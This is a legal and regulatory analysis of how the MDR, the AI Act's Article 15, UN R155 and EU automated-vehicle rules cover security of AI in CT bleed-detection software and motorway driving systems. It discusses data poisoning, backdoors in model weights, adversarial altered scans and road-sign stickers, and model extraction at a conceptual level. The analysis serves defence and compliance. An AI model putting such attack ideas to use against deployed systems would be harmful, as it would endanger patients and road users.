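The MDR sets out its security duties in separate points of Annex I, the list of general safety and performance requirements for devices, rather than in a chapter on cybersecurity. Point 17.2 requires makers to develop software in line with the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, verification, validation and risk management, including information security. Point 18.8 requires them to design devices to protect, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop the devices from working as intended. The IVDR has an equivalent of point 17.2 but not of point 18.8.

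Point 17.4 is mainly a duty to inform. The maker must state the minimum hardware, network characteristics and IT security measures that the software needs, and point 23.4(ab) requires the same information in the instructions for use. A hospital installing the CT software should be able to find in those instructions which network connections the server needs and who may access it.

The main guide to these points is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-16. It is not legally binding, but *From Principles to Practice*, a paper giving feedback on the guidance, calls it the most widely accepted framework of its kind in the EU. The Group last revised it in July 2020, and OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-16* (2026) still listed that version in August 2026.

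According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a device should depend as little as possible on the security of its surroundings, and makers may not use point 17.4 to pass their work on to hospitals. A maker should not rely on a hospital's firewall to make up for weaknesses in the device unless it can justify doing so. The maker of the CT software may ask for a separate network segment, but the software itself should also check where scans come from.

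Makers cannot easily dismiss an attack as far-fetched, because the Group assumes that someone may eventually find and exploit any exploitable vulnerability. It treats such vulnerabilities as enabling "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which makers must consider in their risk management. Its example is someone loading data into a medical IT system from an unsecured memory stick.

Too much security can also harm patients. The Group describes an implanted heart device that is protected by strict controls in normal use but must be immediately accessible to emergency staff. The CT software could cause similar harm if it rejected every scan whose origin it could not confirm. A patient with a bleed might then wait at the bottom of the list because of a faulty certificate. It would be safer to pass the scan to the radiologist with a warning that the software has not analysed it.

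MDCG 2019-16 is weaker on AI. Its example hazards, such as denial of service, memory corruption and unauthorised code execution, come from conventional software. The Group recommends checks of security features, fuzz testing (feeding a program malformed input), vulnerability scans and penetration tests. These methods can find an outdated library or an open port, but probably not a backdoor in the model's weights.

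### What Article 15 adds

| Duty in Article 15 | What the MDR already requires | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy, declared to users | Proof of performance, and stated accuracy for measuring functions | Accuracy metrics for all high-risk AI |
| Resilience to errors and faults | Reliable and repeatable performance (point 17.1) | An explicit duty on feedback loops |
| Resilience to unauthorised third parties | Information security and access protection (17.2, 18.8) | Little |
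| Measures against data and model poisoning | Only the general duty in 17.2 | A named duty that reaches back to data collection and suppliers' models |
| Measures against adversarial examples | Only the general duty in 17.2 | A named duty, even if nobody has broken into the device |
| Measures against confidentiality attacks | Information security of the device | Protection against extracting the model or its training data through queries |
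| Measures against model flaws | Verification and validation (17.2) | Unclear |

The MDR arguably already requires makers to defend against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, because point 17.2 requires them to follow the state of the art and researchers have published on these attacks for years. In practice, Article 15 of the AI Act shifts the burden of justification to the maker, who must explain any lack of defences against poisoning. Under the MDR alone, a notified body that wants to see such defences must first show that the state of the art includes them.

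*MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how to comply with both the AI Act and the medical device regulations, the MDR and IVDR. The Medical Device Coordination Group wrote it with the Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states coordinate on the AI Act, and the European Commission published it on 19 June 2025. The two groups note that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and say the AI Act complements them. They list training data and trained models among the assets that makers must secure, and apply the cybersecurity duties to data governance during development.

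Article 11(2) of the AI Act provides for a single set of technical documentation, which must satisfy every requirement of both the AI Act and the MDR. The Medical Device Coordination Group strongly encourages makers to build the AI Act's tests, reports and risk analysis into their MDR procedures. In the CT software's file, the poisoned-label scenario would appear in the same risk analysis as a failed hard disk. The maker would link the scenario to point 17.2 and Article 15(5), to the measures taken and to the test results.

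A notified body might not read that file before the product goes on sale. The groups confirm that the MDR's sampling rules also apply to high-risk AI. The notified body examines the documentation of at least one device per category in class IIa and at least one per generic device group in class IIb. If the CT software is in class IIb, the notified body may sample another of the company's products instead, and might not see the evidence on poisoning until later.

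*MDCG 2025-6* predates the 2026 amendment, so its dates are wrong, and so is its view that each copy of an older product counts separately. Its answers on scope remain useful. The groups treat class I devices with a measuring function as high-risk. They also consider that Annex I alone should prevail where a device falls under both Annex I and Annex III, such as one for emergency triage. That would favour the later date for the CT software.

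### A cybersecurity requirement in device law

The Commission's reform proposal of December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would add an explicit cybersecurity requirement to point 17.4 of Annex I to the MDR. A new Article 87a would involve ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Team-NB (2026), an association of 44 notified bodies, welcomed both changes in a letter on cybersecurity. The association wants decisions about patient safety and device availability to stay with the bodies the MDR set up to make them.

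The new point 17.4 would matter more if medical devices moved to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. In *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the law firm Taylor Wessing expects the proposal to make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. Point 17.4 would then have to cover much of what Article 15 covers. A general duty to provide cybersecurity would clearly cover the password on the server. Whether it covered a poisoned dataset would again depend on what counts as the state of the art, unless the legislators or the Commission added the attacks that Article 15 names.

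### Where the wording is unclear

Nolte and colleagues argue that makers cannot tell from Article 15 how much protection they need. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". They reconcile the two by treating paragraph 4 as the more specific rule. Paragraph 5, however, requires only that systems be "resilient" against attacks. They infer that the law is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, perhaps because makers have more control over their own faults than over outsiders.

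That may be a fair way to allocate blame, but a missed bleed does the same damage whatever caused it. Point 18.8 of the MDR narrows the difference by requiring protection against unauthorised access "as far as possible". It helps less when an attacker alters a scan before it reaches the device or poisons a public dataset, because neither attack requires access to the device.

The duty to perform "consistently" is also hard to apply, because Article 15 does not specify how much variation is acceptable. Researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a metric over time, meaning the average squared distance from its mean. Suppose the CT software finds 95, 94, 96 and 95 per cent of bleeds in four successive quarters, while a competing product finds 99, 91, 98 and 92 per cent. Both average 95 per cent, but the variance is 0.5 for the first product and 12.5 for the second. Even low variance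 does not prove that a model is secure, because a model with a backdoor performs steadily until someone uses the trigger.

The choice of metric can hide much of an attack's effect. Researchers commonly measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between ordinary and altered inputs, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. For example, suppose CT software checks 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a bleed. It finds 45 of the bleeds and correctly passes 900 of the 950 normal scans. If an attacker then alters the scans with bleeds so that the software finds only 15, overall accuracy falls from 94.5% to 91.5%, while the share of bleeds found falls from 90% to 30%.

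| | Ordinary scans | Altered scans | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results among all scans | 94.5% | 91.5% | 3 points |
| Bleeds found | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

A maker that reported only the first row could describe its product as robust. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to specify how makers should choose such metrics. Until those rules exist, a notified body should ask the maker for the second row too.

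Article 15 applies to whole systems, but most research on attacks concerns models. Nolte and colleagues propose that makers assess each component and combine the results. This is difficult because components interact. For example, the step that standardises brightness in the CT software might remove or amplify an attacker's changes, and testing the model alone would not show which.

Some of the criticisms concern scope. "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues interpret it as flaws that let someone exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities, which is sensible but adds little to the rest of the list. They also note that paragraph 4 requires organisational measures while paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones, although the General Data Protection Regulation and the NIS2 Directive require both for security. Requiring two people to approve every change to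 the labels, for example, is an organisational measure and a simple defence against poisoning. Device makers will need such measures anyway, because both the MDR and the AI Act require a quality management system.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) similarly finds that the definition of robustness and the related provisions are not specific enough, and that it is unclear how much detail the coming standards will provide.

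In its letter, Team-NB defends open wording, arguing that "state of the art" is an established benchmark in EU product law and that legislators cannot update technical rules as fast as attackers change their methods. It cites the EU directives on blood, cells and tissues as laws whose technical detail held back innovation. By contrast, a manufacturer can depart from standards and guidance if it can justify a better solution. Flexible rules also leave more to the judgement of notified bodies, which Team-NB represents, but the argument still holds, because a 2024 law prescribing particular defences against adversarial examples would probably be obsolete before it applied to medical devices.

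The argument holds for questions of degree, such as how well a model must withstand altered scans. It does not explain why the legislators left open what a model flaw is or whether paragraph 5 requires organisational measures, because those answers do not change with each new attack. The law could have settled both questions without becoming outdated.

Open legal wording keeps pace with technology only if someone updates the guidance. MDCG 2019-16 is more than six years old, and Team-NB wants a new version and a harmonised standard for device cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues doubt that standards can keep up with the technology. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request standards that would help makers comply with both the AI Act and their sector's law. Until those standards exist, the maker of the CT software must interpret the unclear terms itself and justify its interpretation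 in the technical file, where a notified body can challenge it.

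## What the law requires of automated vehicles

UN R155 applies to vehicle electronics in general and has no provisions specific to machine learning. The maker of the motorway driving system therefore has to work out which of the regulation's duties cover a poisoned dataset or a sticker on a road sign.

### How UN R155 became compulsory

A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes the UN vehicle regulations, and EU law determines which of them carmakers must follow. According to a recital in an EU act on diagnostic data, Article 4(5)(d) of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 obliges manufacturers to meet the applicable requirements on protection against cyberattacks. An annex to the regulation names UN R155 as the source of those requirements. An authority may not approve a vehicle type that fails them.

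The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, lists the EU start dates in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. New types of cars, vans, lorries and buses have had to comply since 6 July 2022, and existing types since 7 July 2024. For vehicles built in small series, the dates are two years later, on 6 July 2024 for new types and 7 July 2026 for existing ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1455* (2025) extends UN R155 to motorcycles, mopeds and light quadricycles. It excludes powered cycles designed to pedal because their manufacturers mostly sell very similar electric bicycles, which the Cyber Resilience Act already covers.

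Some cars on sale today fall under a transitional rule. If a vehicle type was first approved before 1 July 2024 and the carmaker could not develop it under a certified management system, the carmaker only has to show that it adequately considered cybersecurity during development. The rule also covers later extensions of the approval, so a driving system added to an older model may run on electronics designed under the lighter requirement.

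### The company's certificate

A carmaker needs a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS) before it can get a vehicle type approved. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the company submits a description of its processes and a signed declaration, and an approval authority or technical service assesses them. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority can check compliance at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. A carmaker that loses its certificate can also lose approval for every vehicle type that depends on it.

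The processes must cover three phases:

- *Development* runs until the authority approves the vehicle type. It includes collecting road recordings, labelling them and training the first models.
- *Production* lasts as long as the carmaker builds the type.
- *Post-production* ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation.

If a carmaker builds a model until 2034 and the last car stays on the road until 2055, the carmaker must monitor for attacks on the model's driving system for 21 years after production ends. During that time, it must keep its risk assessment current and check whether its defences still work against newly discovered threats. It must also deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with threats that require a response, but UN R155 does not define that timeframe.

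The carmaker must also show how it manages its dependence on contracted suppliers, service providers and its own sub-organisations. A company that labels road images is clearly a service provider. A pre-trained model that an engineer downloads for free is harder to classify, because there may be no contract and nobody to answer questions. The carmaker remains responsible for the model however it is classified, since only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under UN R155.

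This responsibility is difficult to exercise in practice. *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* (Oberti, Abrate and colleagues, 2024) reports that the complete vehicle architecture often remains undisclosed and that companies do not share their risk analyses uniformly. A supplier of lidar perception software may not know whether the car would brake on lidar data alone, and so cannot judge how serious a flaw in its model is. The paper also notes that some suppliers want their own certificates.

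The UN working group on vehicle cybersecurity is discussing whether the same authority must issue both the company's certificate and the vehicle approval. Germany proposed this requirement, and industry associations oppose it as an administrative burden. The group had reached no consensus by September 2026, according to minutes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A single authority would be better placed to deal with poisoned data, because it would examine both the company's control of its labels, during the company audit, and the resulting model in the vehicle.

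### What each vehicle type must have

For each vehicle type, the carmaker must identify the critical elements and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers how they interact with one another and with external systems. The maker of the motorway system must therefore assess the camera, the fusion software and the update server together as well as separately. For instance, an intruder on the server might replace the camera model, and the fusion software might then give the camera's output priority over that of a working radar.

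The carmaker must protect the vehicle against every risk it has identified, using "proportionate" mitigations. Annex 5 of UN R155 lists threats in Part A and mitigations in Parts B and C. The carmaker must apply the listed mitigations that are relevant to the risks it has identified. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the carmaker must use a suitable alternative, so it cannot justify an ineffective measure on the ground that the annex lists it. The carmaker must also manage the supplier-related risks of the particular vehicle type.

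UN R155 requires vehicles to have measures that detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring and provide data for forensic analysis. It does not specify which data. Suppose a car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist. If the car has stored only its final list of detected objects, investigators will see an obstacle 40 metres ahead and may not be able to tell a laser attack from a software fault. The original lidar returns and the camera images from the same moment would help them much more, but these recordings take up space and can show where people drive. UN R155 requires the manufacturer's monitoring to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly on consent.

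### Where attacks on AI fit in Annex 5

Part A describes 30 kinds of threat with 67 numbered examples. Most concern servers, communication channels, updates and access to electronics. Several attacks on AI fall under these headings, though the matching mitigation is sometimes of little use.

| Attack on the driving system | Closest entry in Part A | Listed mitigation | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite positions or messages from other vehicles | 4.1, spoofed messages | Verify authenticity and integrity | Good |
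| Break-in at the servers that collect recordings and send updates | 1.1 to 1.3, attacks through back-end servers | Security controls and access control | Good |
| Replacement of the model file during an update | 12.1 to 12.4, compromised updates | Secure update procedures and key storage | Good |
| Pre-trained component with a backdoor | 27.1, compromised parts or supplies | Best practices in development | Partial |
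| Copying the model from the car | 19.1, extraction of proprietary software | Access control | Good |
| Manipulation of a sensor on the car | 32.1, manipulated sensor information | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Partial |
| Roadside laser aimed at the lidar | 16.3, interference with wireless systems or sensors | Security controls for remote access | Poor |
| Poisoned training data | None | None | – |
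| Altered road sign | None | None | – |

The example for entry 32.1 is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. The magnet changes what the sensor measures without breaking into any software, much as a laser changes what a lidar measures. But the listed mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which someone using a laser from the roadside doesn't need.

Annex 5 makes a more useful suggestion, which is to compare data from different sources. If the camera reads a limit of 130 km/h where the map gives 80, the mismatch is a reason to doubt the sign. However, UNECE places this suggestion beside entry 20.3, on getting around monitoring systems such as mileage records, and says only that it "could" help. The entry on manipulated sensors has no such suggestion.

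Several entries come close to covering poisoned training data. Entry 12.3 describes software that someone has manipulated before an intact update process delivers it. A model trained on false labels would also arrive properly signed and installed, but the attacker would have changed the data rather than the software, and the carmaker's own engineers would have produced the faulty weights. Entry 1.1, on insiders who abuse their access to back-end servers, would cover an employee who changes labels on a server connected to the fleet. It does not clearly cover a contractor who mislabels images on a separate platform before the first car is sold.

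The entries on the list fit road signs less closely. Entry 6.1 concerns information from an untrusted source, but it is listed among threats to communication channels, and its remedy is to verify that messages are authentic. A vehicle cannot apply that remedy to a road sign, which has no digital signature to check as a radio message can.

### How firmly "any other relevant risk" fills the gap

Under paragraph 7.3.3, the carmaker must consider all the threats in Part A "as well as any other relevant risk". It must likewise consider other relevant threats in its management system, and UNECE calls Part A a "baseline". A carmaker therefore cannot ignore poisoning and altered signs just because the annex omits them.

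The definitions of risk and vulnerability support treating the effects of poisoned data as vulnerabilities. A risk is the potential that a threat will exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and cause harm, and a vulnerability is a weakness of an asset. A driving model that overlooks motorcycles whenever a certain pattern appears has such a weakness, whether it came from false labels or a tampered component.

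The duty probably covers altered road signs, but no provision settles the point, and a carmaker could contest the duty more easily here. UN R155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats "to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign leaves every component intact. However, the magnet example shows that the regulation also covers physical interference with what a sensor measures. Annex 5 also lists an effect on the safe operation of the vehicle among the impacts to consider, and the effect on road users is the same whether someone deceives the camera or breaks into it.

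It is also unclear who decides which risks are relevant. An authority can check the threats listed in Part A one by one, but for an unlisted risk, it first has to persuade the carmaker that the risk is relevant. The provision on refusing approval also names only the Part A threats, though it applies to any breach of paragraph 7.3. Once a carmaker records a risk in its assessment, the duty to protect the vehicle against it is unconditional, which gives the carmaker some incentive to leave doubtful risks out.

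Authorities could reduce the uncertainty together. Each must tell the others which methods and minimum performance levels it applies, and the others have 14 days to comment. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that binds them all. One authority that insisted on evidence about poisoned data could therefore lead to a shared rule. Until then, a carmaker may prefer an authority that asks for less evidence, since an approval from one member state is valid throughout the EU.

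There is also pressure to update the list. On 13 February 2026 the NIS Cooperation Group, in which member states coordinate on cybersecurity, adopted a risk assessment of connected and automated vehicles and their supply chains. It identifies 107 risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *NIS Cooperation Group adopted risk assessment concerning connected and automated vehicles* (2026). UN R155 does not refer to the assessment, but a carmaker would find it awkward to call a risk irrelevant when EU governments had jointly identified it. In September the UN working group invited its members to consider "a general refresh of Annex 5". The invitation was connected to remotely operated driving systems, so it may or may not lead to entries on AI.

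### An effect on the repair market

UN R155 is also part of a commercial dispute about access to cars. Entry 18.3 in the annex lists attacks through the diagnostic port, the socket that workshops use to read faults and change settings. The annex requires security controls on such interfaces. Carmakers have installed secure gateways that block commands from tools the carmaker has not authorised. This can raise costs for independent workshops or lose them business.

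A.T.U., a German workshop chain, and Carglass, which replaces windscreens, challenged the conditions that Fiat Chrysler's Italian company had set for access to on-board diagnostics. These included registration, a paid subscription and an internet connection to a server chosen by the manufacturer. On 5 October 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled in Case C-296/22 that manufacturers may not add conditions beyond those in Regulation (EU) 2018/858, and that UN R155 does not change this. IGARR's summary of the access rules, *Updates on access to vehicle on-board diagnostics (OBD) requirements* (2025), concludes that the law at that time prevented manufacturers from taking effective security measures.

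That conclusion is understandable from an engineer's point of view, but UN R155 states that it does not affect laws on access by authorised parties. The conflict also arises in automated driving. After replacing a windscreen, a workshop often has to recalibrate the camera behind it, which requires access to the perception system that an attacker would want to alter.

The Commission has since changed the access rules through Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699. In *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways*, the law firm Noerr writes that security measures are now permissible in principle, and expects the dispute to shift to whether a manufacturer's particular security plan complies with EU law. Carmakers will usually also have to amend their contracts with diagnostic tool makers.

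### The EU rules for driverless vehicles

UN R155 applies to a car whether or not it can drive itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) adds requirements for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking.

This regulation does not cover the motorway driving system, which hands control to the driver while the car is moving at speed. In a car that a person can also drive, the regulation allows the driver and the system to exchange control only at a standstill. The Commission leaves vehicles that still depend on a driver to UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems. The rules for driverless vehicles still show what EU law requires when no driver can take over.

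The driverless rules add little on cybersecurity. The manufacturer must protect the system from unauthorised access in accordance with UN R155. Its safety analysis must cover intentional tampering and cyber threats, but it relies on the UN R155 analysis for cyber threats. If that analysis omits altered signs, the driverless rules do not expressly require the manufacturer to add them. The manufacturer must also ensure effective communication between its safety and cybersecurity departments. This is sensible, because otherwise neither department might deal with a misread sign.

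The regulation is more demanding about accidental errors. The vehicle must detect and respond to traffic signs, and the tests include different speed-limit signs. The manufacturer must show that perception is robust against sensor malfunctions and adverse environmental conditions. It therefore has to know how its camera handles signs that are dirty or half hidden by snow. Such tests give some protection against crude tampering, but a sticker optimised against the model may cause it to misread a clean sign in perfect weather.

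The regulation's overall safety target has the same weakness as an ordinary error rate. The regulation suggests an indicative criterion of 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 shuttles each running 3,000 hours a year (3 million hours in total) would average 0.3 deaths a year. But someone who finds a sign alteration that misleads one shuttle can use it on every passing shuttle of the same type.

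The data requirements would help investigators somewhat. The system must record 17 kinds of event, such as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and failures, each with the time, position and software version. The Commission recommends space for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use, and requires protection against manipulation of the stored data. Investigators could use the software version to link a series of strange braking events to one release of a model. The required data do not include camera images or lidar returns, however, so the record may show that a shuttle braked but not what its sensors received.

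The regulation requires manufacturers that use continuous learning algorithms to document the data processing. The duty does not apply to models whose weights stay fixed between updates, even though an attacker could have poisoned their training data just as easily.

From 2022, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of a type per year in the EU. The latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March 2026, sets out the technical requirements for lifting that limit for automated valet parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h. A further act on EUR-Lex brings automated valet parking systems into ordinary vehicle approval.

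The amendment adds one new security duty, which applies if the parking system relies on information from outside the vehicle. The manufacturer must ensure that this information is available, compatible and secure. This goes further than the duty to prevent unauthorised access, because it covers the information itself. For example, if the vehicle uses a car park's cameras to locate pedestrians, an attacker who controls the cameras could hide a child from it. The manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance even if another company runs the car park. It must also extend its safety management arrangements to the service providers involved in development and operation.

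### The UN regulation of 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that use type approval and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the governments concerned on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

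A draft global regulation from January required a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This standard is helpful for cases involving altered signs. A careful driver would not accelerate to 130 km/h in a construction zone because of a few stickers on a sign, so a system that did so would fail the standard whatever caused the error.

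The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, documented safety case and in-use monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This approach can accommodate new attacks without a change in the law, but it makes the authority's job harder because the authority must judge whether the manufacturer's argument has left something out.

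The regulation provides for in-service monitoring and a data storage system for automated driving. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) states that this system gives public bodies unprecedented access to data. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, states that the parallel regulation for countries without type approval follows the principles of UN R155 on cybersecurity.

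The accompanying guidance is still a draft, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal that would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat identified to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's small computers. An earlier version required a report only if a unit was compromised. Manufacturers would therefore report sooner, but an altered road sign might still not count, because it neither attacks nor changes a control unit. The UN forum discusses AI separately, in an informal working group whose sixth session was scheduled for February 2026, according to a GlobalAutoRegs meeting list (2026).

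### What Article 109 of the AI Act could change

Article 109 of the AI Act adds a paragraph to Article 11 of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the provision on automated vehicles. The new paragraph requires the Commission to take into account the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act when it adopts implementing acts under Article 11(2) on AI systems that are safety components.

No act adopted under this duty had appeared by early December 2026. The driverless rules of 2022 and the parking amendment both rest on Article 11(2), but the Commission adopted them before the new paragraph began to apply on 27 July 2026. The recitals and articles of the parking amendment do not mention the AI Act. The next amendment to the driverless rules could be the first to show how the Commission applies Article 109.

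"Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so the Commission could decide that UN R155 already deals adequately with some of the attacks named in Article 15(5). That would be hard to justify for poisoned training data, because Annex 5 of UN R155 neither lists it as a threat nor gives a mitigation for it. A reasonable implementing act would require manufacturers to record where their training data came from, who could change it and how they checked it for tampering. It could also require tests with deliberately altered road signs.

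Article 109 binds the Commission, not the UN forum, so it does not oblige anyone to add AI attacks to Annex 5. It may also not affect the motorway driving system. The EU makes UN Regulation No. 157 compulsory by referring to it in an annex to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, and could later do the same with UN Regulation No. 185. If the Commission relies on such references and never writes its own technical rules for motorway systems, it will not adopt the kind of act to which Article 109 applies.

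## What "state of the art" security means

Neither the AI Act nor the MDR defines "state of the art", and UN R155 does not use the term. The level of protection a maker must provide still depends on it. A notified body might ask the maker of the CT software to test its model against altered scans, and the maker might think this excessive. They could disagree about what the law requires even if they agreed on every word of Article 15.

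### Common practice, proven practice and research

"State of the art" could mean *common practice*, what most makers in the sector already do. For imaging software, that might be access controls, encrypted connections and signed updates, without any test against adversarial examples. The phrase could also mean *best proven practice*, measures that have worked in tests and that specialists recognise, even if few device makers use them yet. On the most demanding reading, it would mean the *research frontier*, including methods that one laboratory has published and nobody has tried in a product.

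German law has separate terms for similar levels, which the Federal Constitutional Court distinguished in its 1978 decision on the nuclear reactor at Kalkar. "Generally recognised rules of technology" follow the prevailing opinion among practitioners. The "state of the art" (*Stand der Technik*) is closer to the front of technical development, so it can include measures that most companies have not yet adopted. The "state of science and technology" follows the latest scientific knowledge. At that level, if scientists consider a precaution necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence.

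The German version of Article 8 of the AI Act mixes the first two levels in the phrase *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*. The Kalkar decision therefore cannot settle what Article 8 means, and EU terms have their own meaning in any case. But the decision shows why the choice of level matters, since at the strictest level nobody could sell the CT software until researchers had found a complete defence against adversarial examples.

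### Which reading fits each law

| Provision | Wording | What it applies to | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 8 and recital 74 | "generally acknowledged state of the art" | All high-risk requirements, including cybersecurity | Best proven practice |
| MDR, Annex I, point 17.2 | "state of the art" | Development of software | Best proven practice |
| UN R155, paragraph 7.3.4 | "proportionate" mitigations | Every risk the carmaker has identified | None; the risk sets the level |
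| UN R155, paragraph 7.3.8 | "consensus standards" | Cryptographic modules | Common practice |
| UN R155, Annex 5 | "best practices" | Software and hardware development | Best proven practice |

The words "generally acknowledged" in the *AI Act* rule out the research frontier, because a method from a single paper is not generally acknowledged. Common practice among device makers is also a poor reading, because Article 8 refers to the state of the art "on AI and AI-related technologies", which makes the AI field the comparison. Otherwise a maker could excuse a missing defence against data poisoning by showing that its competitors had none either, and Article 15(5) would have no effect in any sector where makers had not yet begun to adopt defences.

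The 2026 amendment supports the same conclusion. In Recital 12, which concerns AI that generates intimate images, the European Parliament and Council regard safeguards as adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce it in the specific case. This is only indirect evidence for Article 15, but it suggests that adopting measures standard in the field is not enough without proof that they work in the product. The amended Article 17(2) lets small companies scale their quality management to their size, provided they keep the necessary rigour and level of protection. A start-up may keep simpler records than a large imaging company, but its size does not justify weaker security.

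Article 25(4) also requires a maker and the supplier of a model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. A maker that downloads a free image-recognition model must therefore reach the same level of security without a right to help from the model's publisher.

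Point 17.2 of the *MDR* annex on software refers to the "state of the art", while points 1 and 4 of the same annex refer to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, treats the two phrases as equivalent, although the difference could be read as setting a stricter test for software than for the rest of the device. The standard describes the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, which need not be the most advanced solution. A defence would qualify if several groups had reproduced its results, but not on the basis of one promising experiment.

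*UN R155* ties the required level of security to the risk. An ordinary measure may be enough for a small risk, while a serious risk may call for more than the industry usually does. The carmaker must also test, before approval, whether its measures are effective. The rule on consensus standards covers only cryptographic modules, and even there UNECE lets manufacturers depart from the standards if they justify it. The rule does not govern how well a camera model resists being fooled by an altered road sign. For that, the carmaker should ask its approval authority which minimum performance level it applies.

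The latest research still matters if someone is injured and sues. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new product liability law, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997, in Case C-300/95, the European Court of Justice interpreted the similar defence in the older directive as referring to the most advanced knowledge, provided it was accessible. A manufacturer may therefore be free to sell a product without experimental security measures, but it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that it did not know about a published attack.

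### What a harmonised standard changes

With a harmonised standard, the maker can avoid much of this argument. The European Commission requests the standard, and CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, usually write it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the substance of the text and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits the reference for publication in the Official Journal. Once the reference is published, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

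The standard remains voluntary, and the presumption is rebuttable. A notified body still checks whether the manufacturer applied the standard correctly, and an authority can show that a product is unsafe even if it meets the standard. A manufacturer must prove that its method is good enough only if it does not follow the standard.

In its standardisation request, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard mainly supports Article 17. The CT software's maker can use it to show that its processes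 are in order, but it gives no presumption that the model withstands altered scans.

Where no standard covers a requirement, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41, which carry the same presumption. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still counted these as delayed. Without a standard or a common specification, the maker has to show for itself that it meets the requirement. Annex IV of the AI Act requires a detailed description of the solutions adopted and a list of any other standards applied. Annex II of the MDR requires the maker to justify, validate and verify its solutions. Uncited standards, official guidance and published research can support the maker's argument, but none obliges a notified body to accept it.

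Carmakers cannot use the AI Act's presumption of conformity, since Article 40 is not among the provisions that apply to Section B products. Machinery makers may rely on AI Act standards until machinery law has its own, but the legislators made no such exception for cars. A carmaker can still cite an AI Act standard as evidence that a mitigation is appropriate, and the approval authority will decide how much weight to give it.

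### Where the main standards stand

The document closest to Article 15(5) is CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* (2026), which covers the security of high-risk AI systems. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the attacks that Article 15(5) names. It also covers tests, acceptance criteria and documentation. The draft went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. In Germany, the enquiry ran until 15 July, according to the national standards body, DIN (2026).

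The draft would settle some of the questions that Article 15 leaves open. It defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits to compromise the system. It defines "control" as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack. This definition supports counting the radiologist's reading of each scan as a control. Controls can be organisational as well as technical, although the annex of organisational controls is only a recommendation.

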